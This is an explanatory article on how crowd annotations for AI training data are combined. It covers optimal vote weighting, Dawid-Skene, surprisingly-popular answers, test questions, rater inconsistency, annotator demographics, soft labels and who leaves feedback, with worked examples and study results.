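Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely before anyone votes. An annotator with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is correct and 1 − p if B is correct. By Bayes' rule, the vote therefore multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p), while a vote for B divides the odds by the same amount. If the annotators are independent, the factors from different votes multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each annotator's weight is

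w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total weight is the more probable one. No other rule can be right more often, because this one always picks the more probable answer given the votes. An annotator at 0.5 has a weight of zero. An annotator at 0.3 has a negative weight, so a vote from them for A counts in favour of B.

Suppose one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 votes for A and five with an accuracy of 0.6 vote for B. The single annotator has a weight of log 9, or 2.20. Each of the five has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.405, for a total of 2.03. A wins despite being outvoted five to one, but its probability of being correct is only 54%. If the single annotator's accuracy is really 0.88, the weight drops to 1.99 and B wins, so a small error in estimating accuracy can change the answer that even the best rule gives.

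*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to K options, with weight log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, the annotator with 0.9 accuracy has a weight of 3.30 and each annotator with 0.6 accuracy has 1.50, so three ordinary annotators who agree can now outvote the expert. Their agreement is better evidence than it was with two options because people who make independent mistakes will rarely pick the same wrong answer out of three. This holds only if no wrong answer is especially tempting.

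Ai and colleagues also simulated four independent voters with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 10,000 questions with two options. A simple majority, with ties broken at random, was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the best voter alone. Weighting the votes optimally gave 91.4%. So counting votes equally can lose much of the benefit of a good annotator, and optimal weighting may be only slightly more accurate than trusting the best annotator.

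### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers usually don't know how accurate their annotators are. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate accuracy from the votes themselves. They wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers that sometimes conflicted. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the move from majority voting to modeling annotator error this way a milestone.

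The method repeats a short loop, which *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that collected labels for videos of people's facial expressions, describes in roughly these steps:

1. Guess the correct label for every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator departs from them.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
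4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The full version keeps a probability for each possible label instead of a single guess. It also estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. Write π_j(k, l) for the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k. Then the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

(share of items with true label k) × π_1(k, l_1) × π_2(k, l_2) × …

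with one factor for each annotator who labelled the item.

The separate error rates are useful when annotators lean in one direction. For example, an annotator might mark 95% of spam as spam, but also half of all genuine messages. Their "spam" label raises the odds that a message is spam by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95/0.5), while their "genuine" label raises the odds that it is genuine by a factor of 10 (0.5/0.05). A majority vote would count both labels equally.

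Multiplying the factors is valid only if, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) puts it, annotators' responses are independent once the true label is fixed. Dawid and Skene's method therefore keeps Condorcet's assumption of independence, though it drops his assumption of equal accuracy.

### How the methods compare

On ordinary labelling tasks, the method tends to do better than majority vote. Wullschleger and colleagues compared both with several newer methods on six datasets that have expert answers. Some of the newer methods come from the theory of exams and estimate each item's difficulty and each annotator's ability. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100.

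| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike animals | 5.0 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.8 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 5.6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10.0 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Small photographs, many labels | 51.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Small photographs, few labels | 3.0 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 |

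The gains are largest for music genres, where the majority was least reliable, and disappear when fifty people label each item. With three labels per photograph, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority vote. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller point out in *Utilizing supervised models to infer consensus labels and their quality* that the method struggles with items that have few labels, which may explain this. In Crowd-Kit, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 89.7% to 94.0% on one real dataset and lowered it from 76.3% to 74.8% on another.

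Herde and colleagues ranked 13 ways of training a model on crowd labels over 35 datasets, and majority vote consistently came last. The evidence is narrower than the number of datasets suggests, because they are seven versions each of five collections, and the researchers deliberately kept the workers' worst labels in three of the seven versions. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) favors majority vote for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, citing earlier studies in which simple majorities beat complex models that had overfitted to noise. The two findings are compatible, because other methods have more room to improve on majority vote when the labels are worse.

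Better labels lead to somewhat better models. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained classifiers on simulated votes about shop products. For one type of classifier, training on Dawid-Skene labels gave F1 scores 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than training on majority-vote labels.

Majority vote and Dawid-Skene can both mislead a developer who wants to know how far to trust each label. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that methods assign to labels with how often the labels are right, using 39 datasets labelled by people. The average gap was about 12 percentage points for majority vote and 14 for Dawid-Skene. Majority vote is underconfident because the share of votes is a poor guide to the probability of being right. In Condorcet's example with 101 voters, about 60%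 vote for the correct answer, yet the majority is right 98% of the time. Dawid-Skene tends to be overconfident. A likely cause is its assumption that people make mistakes independently, which leads it to count ten people who repeat one mistake as ten pieces of evidence.

Many of the judgements developers collect about chatbots are ratings, but Dawid-Skene treats a scale from 1 to 5 as five unrelated categories, so it can't use the fact that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if quality varies continuously, Dawid-Skene's accuracy stays below the best achievable level however many items people rate.

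### When most annotators share a false belief

All of these comparisons use tasks on which the crowd is mostly right and its errors are mostly scattered. The method gives very different results when a majority has learned the same wrong thing.

Suppose ten annotators judge whether each of ten American cities is the capital of its state. Seven believe the capital is always the state's largest city, and the other three know the capitals.

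| Cities | The seven say | The three say | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, Denver, Atlanta, Phoenix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pittsburgh, Buffalo, Tucson | No | No | No |
| Philadelphia, Chicago, Detroit | Yes | No | No |

A simple version of the algorithm estimates one accuracy per annotator and makes a single best guess for each city in each round. It starts from the majority vote, so it wrongly guesses that Philadelphia, Chicago and Detroit are capitals. When it compares the annotators with its guesses, the seven in the majority match all ten and the other three match only seven. In fact, those three annotators are right about all ten cities, and the majority is right about only seven.

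Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to each annotator's record avoids infinite weights. The seven then each have 11 correct answers to 1 mistake, for a weight of log 11, or 2.40. The three each have 8 to 4, for a weight of log 2, or 0.69. On Philadelphia, the total is 16.8 for "yes" and 2.1 for "no". The weights turn a 7-to-3 lead into an 8-to-1 lead, and the implied odds that Philadelphia is the capital are about 2.4 million to 1. The guesses haven't changed, so the next round gives the same weights and the algorithm stops.

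The algorithm would also have stopped at the correct answers if it had started from them. The three would have had a weight of 2.40 each and the seven 0.69 each, and "no" would have won on Philadelphia by 7.2 to 4.9. But the wrong solution fits the model better, because three people are more likely than seven to all make the same three mistakes if their errors are independent. The algorithm cannot represent the real explanation, that the seven share one belief.

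Wullschleger and colleagues discuss a related ambiguity in the models from exam theory, which can fit the votes equally well if every label, annotator ability and item difficulty is reversed. They avoid this by starting from the majority vote, and say that the reversed solution is likely only if more than half of the labels are wrong. This is a reasonable safeguard against reversing every label, but it doesn't help when a false belief affects only some questions, as in the example, where 79 of the 100 individual answers are correct. They also warn that their estimates of ability could be biased against people who hold valid minority views, a problem that becomes more serious when disagreement isn't error.

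Simpler rules can do similar damage. If only one of five annotators noticed a mistake, NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three scores that agree most would discard that annotator's score.

Language models used as annotators also share mistakes. Ai and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice exam questions and selected those where at least two models chose the same wrong option. Majority vote naturally did badly on these questions, getting only 17.2% right. Weighting the votes, with weights estimated from the models' agreement, raised this to 24.8%, which still left about three quarters of the answers wrong.

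### Asking people to predict the vote

In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to identify a correct minority answer without an answer key. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

In the standard example, the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65% of people answer "yes" and 35% answer "no", so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. On average, people predict that 75% will answer "yes" and 25% will answer "no". Because "no" gets 10 points more than predicted, the method chooses it.

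The method works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others don't, so they still expect most people to answer yes. People who think Philadelphia is the capital have no particular reason to expect disagreement, so they predict a larger majority for yes. If they predict that 80% will answer yes, and the people who answer no predict 66%, the average prediction is 75%.

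A more general argument compares two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. More people would vote yes in the first world, though yes might win in both. People who are unsure which world they live in will predict a yes vote somewhere between the two results. The actual vote comes from only one world, so the yes vote will be higher than predicted if Philadelphia is the capital and lower if it isn't. As Ai and colleagues explain, Prelec's team showed that with infinitely many voters of the same kind, the method always finds the right answer.

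The argument depends on people being able to predict each other's answers. In the example with ten annotators, suppose the seven expect 90% of people to say that Philadelphia is the capital. If the three know how common the mistake is and expect 70%, the average prediction is 84%. Only 70% actually say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method corrects the majority. But if the three know just as much geography and assume that everyone else knows the capital too, they might expect only 10% to say yes. The average prediction then falls to 66%, which makes "yes" surprisingly popular, and the method confirms the mistake.

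A minority can also know that most people disagree with it and still be wrong. Suppose 90% of people say that astronauts landed on the Moon, but on average people predict that 95% will say so. The surprisingly popular answer is then that they didn't land, because 10% of people give that answer and the average prediction was 5%. The method can't distinguish special knowledge from a conspiracy theory if the people who hold it expect others to disagree.

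The method can also reduce accuracy when voters share no mistake for it to correct. In Ai and colleagues' simulation with four independent voters, a version that calculated the predictions from past patterns of agreement was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for majority vote. The researchers argue that capable language models have fewer of the systematic biases that the method exploits in people. Their results on questions where several models share a wrong answer suggest that such biases remain, but a developer would need a way to tell which questions are affected.

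Using the method for training data also requires a second answer from every annotator on every item, which existing datasets of votes and clicks don't contain.

### Test questions with known answers

The most direct way to measure annotators' accuracy is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows. Ustalov and colleagues call these golden tasks and list them among the standard quality-control methods. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026), the optimal rule counts each annotator's errors against known answers, and Dawid-Skene approximates that rule when no answers are known.

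A few known answers can overrule a mistaken majority. Suppose the developer has looked up Boston, Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and Chicago. The seven annotators get two of the four right, and the other three get all four right. With the same imaginary answers as before, each of the seven has a weight of zero and each of the three has a weight of log 5, or about 1.61. On Detroit, which the developer hasn't looked up, "no" now wins by 4.8 to 0.

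Known answers also help reduce overconfidence. Singer and colleagues used them to fit a single number that makes all of a method's probabilities more or less extreme. For Dawid-Skene, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 14 percentage points to 6.

Part of the cost is paying experts to supply the answers. Herde and colleagues call validation data with expert labels "either impractical or expensive" in this setting, and Ai and colleagues give the same reason for trying to do without it. The rest is paying annotators for the time they spend on test items. If each person labels 200 items and 20 of them are tests, a tenth of the labelling budget produces no new labels.

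Even 20 tests give only a rough estimate of an annotator's accuracy. Someone who gets 18 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 97%, which corresponds to a weight between 0.8 and 3.5. In the earlier vote of one against five, lowering a weight from 2.20 to 1.99 was enough to reverse the result. A small set of tests can identify people who answer at random, but can't set precise weights for people who are all fairly good.

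The choice of test questions matters at least as much as their number. If the developer had tested the ten annotators only on Boston, Denver, Pittsburgh and Tucson, all ten would have scored full marks, and the seven would still have outvoted the three on Philadelphia. To catch the mistake, the developer has to include a large city that isn't a capital, which requires suspecting that people mistake large cities for capitals.

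## How opinion and bias get into the labels

Test questions help only when the developer can look up the answer, which isn't possible for a score out of 100 for a chatbot's greeting. In PRISM, the dataset behind the South African example, one person said "Hello" to a model on three occasions, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this case to raise a question of validity, meaning how well a recorded judgement measures what developers think it measures. They argue that developers should check whether people's answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

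### Five reasons why labels differ

An annotator may give a score by mistake. One PRISM user wrote, "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", and the model repeated the sentence word for word. The user scored this reply 91 once and 50 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the 91 to inattention or confusion about the task. That is likely, but the user might instead have taken the repetition for agreement and liked it.

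Two annotators may also hold different views. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found pairs of annotators who had highlighted exactly the same words in a post, although one called it hate speech and the other called it offensive. Both had evidently read the post, but it is unclear whether they disagreed about the post or about what "hate speech" means.

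Someone with no opinion may still give a score because the form requires one. Ghafouri and colleagues explain the greeting's scores this way because they couldn't think of any preference that would put it at both ends of the scale. But PRISM users scored rival models' replies side by side, so the same greeting might have looked good next to a broken reply and dull next to a lively one.

People also make up views on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. When a user asked whether Kanye was a good role model, the model replied that it had no strong opinion, and the user scored this reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply seems balanced to someone thinking about fairness and evasive to someone who wants an answer. Unlike the greeting, it gives people something to have a view about, but their view depends on which consideration comes to mind first.

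Lastly, annotators may interpret the same question differently. When asked which reply is more helpful, one may pick the more informative reply and another the more comforting one. The dataset will record a disagreement even if they agree on which reply is more informative and which is more comforting.

A single label from each person can't separate these cases. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

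label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the item's true value, β_j is error caused by a hard or ambiguous item, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency and σ_ijt is a momentary error. For subjective tasks, they also let the true value differ from person to person. In one of their examples, two people judge the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One answers "true" twice and the other "false" twice, so the difference is stable. In another, someone says that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and later says that it isn't. After one round of questions, either error could have been a slip.

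Having people rate the same reply twice shows how much of their disagreement is momentary. Suppose many people rate a reply and their scores have a variance of 400. They then rate it again, and the average squared difference between each person's two scores is also 400. Each difference includes two independent momentary errors, so the variance of a single error is 200. Momentary error therefore accounts for half of the variance in the original scores.

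Momentary errors may not be independent, though. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' judgements in the same direction, but they haven't yet tested this.

| Source of the difference | Same person, same question again | Same person, question reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Answer usually changes | Answer usually changes |
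| Real difference of view | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| No view | Answer often changes | Answer often changes |
| View made up on the spot | Answer may change | Answer often follows the wording |
| Different reading of the question | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same unless the new wording removes the ambiguity |

Repeating and rewording questions can therefore detect three of the five, though this doesn't cleanly separate a slip from the lack of a view. It also can't distinguish a real difference of view from a different reading of the criteria, because people answer consistently in both cases. To distinguish those, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether some groups respond unexpectedly to particular items.

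### Do people agree with themselves?

Survey researchers have studied these problems since the 1960s. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's earlier answers barely predicted their later ones. He argued that many of them had no attitude to measure. Jon Krosnick later argued that people without opinions answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

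Psychologists found that people may work out their preference while answering a question, even when they care about it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Chatbot developers collect both choices and ratings, so the first result is a problem for them because which reply wins could depend on the format.

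Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete replies is often easier than answering an abstract political question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They expect more trouble with value judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

One analysis of the PRISM dataset compared scores that the same person had given to nearly identical material. It counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent and found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs, or 19.9%. An appendix using the same similarity cutoff reports 43,933 pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. The median annotator's rate was 56.4%, which is close to the second figure but hard to reconcile with the first. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and identical replies. In the other 71, the replies may have deserved different scores.

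The researchers then classified the 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers attributed 25 of the gaps to people having no view, 14 to views made up on the spot, 4 to inattention or confusion about the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These counts depend heavily on what the researchers thought a person could plausibly care about. They saw no basis for a preference in the 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk, so they attributed all of them to people having no view. The finding that small talk produces answers without views is therefore largely a result of how they sorted the cases.

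In *PluriHarms*, the source of the second dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar requests. They found seven pairs and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. For those three, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases a person rated the other request more than 15 points higher.

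The largest gap was between one person's ratings of two requests about a nuclear reactor. The first asked for steps to override its boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average rating also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, perhaps because maximising power sounds like ordinary engineering. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences largely cancelled out, so the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3.

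### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by about 13 points. If so, keeping or dropping these annotators could matter as much as many decisions about the model.

The paper's appendix supports smaller effects than 18.6% and 13 points. The researchers split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew five at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, so the 18.6% appears to be the sum of both results, although a developer would apply only the first filter.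 The 13 points (13.19) is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

The measure of inconsistency is also different from what the name suggests. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of the same person's ratings

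A person with a low ratio rates different requests on the same theme similarly. But Li and colleagues generated the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should often rate two requests on the same theme differently.

Suppose Ann gives every request about weapons a 90 and every request about school records a 10. Her ratings never vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Ben reads each request closely and gives scores from 10 to 90 in both themes. His ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall, so his ratio is about 1. The filter would keep Ann and drop Ben, even if Ben would give each request the same score again a month later.

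Judging by theme could also explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65). If most themes sound dangerous, someone who judges by theme will rate even mild requests as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. Random answering could also produce it, because random answers average about 50, which looks permissive if attentive people average 65. PluriHarms didn't repeat questions, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

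Age, education, politics and other traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove a particular demographic group. But it removes the half of the panel that was more permissive on average, and some of those people may have been the more careful readers. Until someone tests the same annotators on repeated requests, developers shouldn't assume that the filter only removes noise.

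Repeating identical questions is a fairer test of consistency because it compares people with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and using 15 to 20 repeats to judge each person. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Dropping all of an inconsistent person's labels may be excessive, since someone who scores greetings at random may have settled opinions about medical advice. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting labels improves the resulting reward model.

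### Who the annotators are and what they believe

People can each answer consistently and still regularly disagree with each other. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their identity and beliefs.

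On the anti-Black posts, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower ratings for racism (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also gave lower ratings than liberals (a correlation of −0.44). Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants rating it at 3.59.

The strongest of these correlations is partly due to overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale counts denial of racial inequality as a racist belief, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with that post are unlikely to call it racist. The result is still useful because it shows how a political opinion can become a toxicity label without anyone asking about politics.

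The pattern was different for other posts, as people with more traditional values found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people with high racist-belief scores (0.29) than with those of people with low scores (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

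Newer studies generally find smaller effects. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Liberals were stricter than conservatives about anti-Black posts but more lenient about these chatbot requests, so a single adjustment can't correct for politics. The effect also depends on the label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, found a moderate association between annotators' ideology and labelling a post "speculation" (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), but only a weak one between party affiliation and the label "conspiracy" (0.07).

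Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed three datasets in which many people labelled the same texts. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

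These results are compatible with the earlier study. Sap and colleagues measured beliefs closely related to the posts and averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which removes some momentary variation. Wang and colleagues looked at single labels and at broad categories such as gender or region, and a person's gender or age is a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs.

Even small differences between groups can change a dataset. Suppose 50% of one group and 56% of another find a phrase offensive. Knowing someone's group barely helps to predict their answer, but a developer who has a thousand people from the second group label the phrase, instead of a thousand from the first, will get about 60 more "offensive" labels. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told language models about annotators' backgrounds and had the models reason about them. The models' balanced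 accuracy at predicting individuals' labels hardly changed, from 58.7% to 58.8%. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text, the mean squared error in the predicted share of "offensive" labels fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

### What the winning label leaves out

GoEmotions is a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 emotion categories. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators tagged it as follows:

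- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

The final dataset kept only tags chosen by at least two people, so the label is "approval". Kucharski points out in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* that most of the annotators didn't choose it. The rule deleted six other emotions, and a strict majority rule would have deleted "approval" as well. The writer is apparently glad that something has finally happened, and the annotators may not have disagreed much about that, since they had to pick from a list with many overlapping words for it.

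The dataset's creators trained a model on the consensus tags, and Kucharski found that it predicted them better than 87% of the human annotators did. The model was trained to reproduce the result of the two-vote rule, while each annotator was trying to describe a comment, so this result doesn't mean that the model understands emotions better than those people.

In HateXplain, three people labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. Muhumuza and colleagues examined the 950 disputed posts in the test set and found that on 405 (42.6%), every annotator had chosen either "hate speech" or "offensive". These annotators all thought something was wrong with the post but differed over how bad it was. A majority vote gives a post the same label whether the annotators split 2–1 or all agreed.

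A model trained on the majority labels matched them on 69.1% of the test posts overall, but on 80.1% of the undisputed posts and 57.9% of the disputed ones. When it made a mistake on a post that annotators had split between hate and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%. These may not be real mistakes, because the model may have chosen the same label as one of the three annotators.

### Is disagreement error or information?

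Developers traditionally treat disagreement among annotators as a sign of poor work, and respond by writing longer guidelines, retraining annotators, or removing the disputed items. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that researchers remain divided over whether disagreement is informative or mainly noise.

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in their influential paper *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement among crowd workers should be treated as information. They asked workers what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed "treats". Another sentence said that with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents", because the sentence only hints at how antibiotics and typhus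 are related. Their disagreement shows that the sentence is unclear, which a single label would hide.

"Truth Is a Lie: Crowd Truth and the Seven Myths of Human Annotation" argues that detailed guidelines can lead annotators to agree on a bad answer. One set of guidelines required annotators to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital, even though the sentence said she had come somewhere else to get away from it.

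Aroyo and Welty go too far when they conclude that outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative. Their workers disagreed about what a sentence expresses, and that disagreement doesn't affect whether antibiotics treat typhus. But their practical point doesn't depend on that conclusion.

Their method, CrowdTruth, gives each possible label a score instead of picking a winner. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, illustrate it with ten workers describing a sound. Five wrote "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". The score for a label is

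score = votes for the label / √(sum of the squared votes for every label)

"Animal" scores 5/√40, or 0.79, and "dog barking" scores 0.47. The majority-rule baseline keeps only "animal". CrowdTruth keeps every label that scores above a chosen cutoff. For sounds, the best cutoff was 0.1, which keeps all five labels.

CrowdTruth had an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.84 for sounds, compared with 0.26 for majority vote. For medical sentences, CrowdTruth scored 0.91 and majority vote scored 0.85. The large gap for sounds makes sense because a sound can have many correct descriptions, and a majority rule discards most of them. The medical gap is less convincing because the researchers chose the cutoff that gave CrowdTruth its best score, and one of them decided who was right when workers and experts disagreed. When they used only the experts' labels as the standard, majority vote did about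 as well as CrowdTruth.

CrowdTruth also removes some workers for disagreeing. It flags workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. This catches people who click at random, but it would also catch someone with an unusual and carefully considered view, especially if no other workers shared it.

Later work suggests that much disagreement about chatbot replies isn't error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and that pure annotation error should account for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

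Muhumuza and colleagues argue that HateXplain's annotators also had real disagreements. Among pairs who disagreed on whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, so careless reading seems unlikely to explain most of these disagreements. But they concede that with three annotators per post, they can't separate real disagreement from noise.

Accidental errors and sincere disagreement can produce identical data. If everyone considers a post hateful, but each person has a 15% chance of clicking "offensive" by accident, three annotators will split 2–1 about 38% of the time. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but 15% of people sincerely consider the post merely offensive, three annotators chosen at random will also split 2–1 about 38% of the time.

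More annotators help only partly. With twenty, accidental clicks at that rate would produce ten or more "offensive" labels about once in 4,000 posts, so an even split must have another cause. But the split could still come from twenty people who have no view and pick at random. Asking the same people again would show whether they had picked at random, and HateXplain could have done this with a small share of its posts.

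Another approach is to use what developers know about the annotators. NUTMEG, a model by Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), estimates a separate correct label for each group, along with how often each annotator answers carelessly. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, standard methods, including Dawid-Skene, increasingly missed the minority's view as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's view with only five labels per item. However, the simulated annotators matched the model's assumption that people always give their group's answer unless they are careless. Real groups are much less uniform. If people agree with their own group barely more often than with other groups, as Wang and colleagues found for offensiveness, the model will count much sincere disagreement within a group as carelessness.

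### Keeping the share of votes

A soft label records how the votes were divided. If two HateXplain annotators choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the majority label is 100% hate speech, while the soft label is 67% hate speech, 33% offensive and 0% normal. Training then minimises

loss = Σ p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

where p_k is the share of votes for label k and q_k is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is zero when the two match. A model that is 90% sure of hate speech would therefore become less sure with the soft label, whereas the majority label would push it towards 100%.

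Muhumuza and colleagues found that soft labels didn't significantly improve accuracy. On posts where annotators were split between "hate" and "offensive", the model trained on soft labels was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on majority labels. They conclude that the problem is how people annotate, and propose replacing the three categories with a graded scale of harm. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, so a model could score perfectly while ignoring the minority. Soft labels did reduce the model's average confidence in its errors on these posts from 71% to 65%, which is closer to what soft labels are meant to do.

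Three votes also give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide. If half of all readers consider a post hateful and half consider it offensive, three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the soft label will then show no disagreement. Aroyo and Welty found that they needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the distribution of answers stabilized, though they expected the number to vary by task. A soft label also preserves mistakes as well as opinions, because an annotator who misread the post contributes a third of the label, the same as one who considered it carefully.

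## Whose votes are counted and how much each weighs

A soft label can preserve the views of everyone who answered, but not of people who didn't. If a chatbot's users fall into two groups of equal size, A and B, and people in group A leave feedback four times as often, group A supplies 80% of the votes. Counting each vote once then gives an average user in group A four times as much influence as one in group B, even though the developer may think of the votes as unweighted.

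A group's share of the votes depends on how many people belong to it, how many of them use the product, how many of those users ever vote, and how often they vote. A difference between groups at any of these stages has the same effect as giving their votes different weights, even though nobody chose those weights.

### Who leaves feedback

Very few users leave explicit feedback. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in about 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese AI assistant. It found only 65 clicks on the dislike button, about one per 600 conversations, but 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. These signals probably come from a wider range of people than the clicks do, but they are harder to interpret, since someone who repeats a question may just want another version of the answer. The data also leaves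 out anyone who didn't choose to share their conversations for research.

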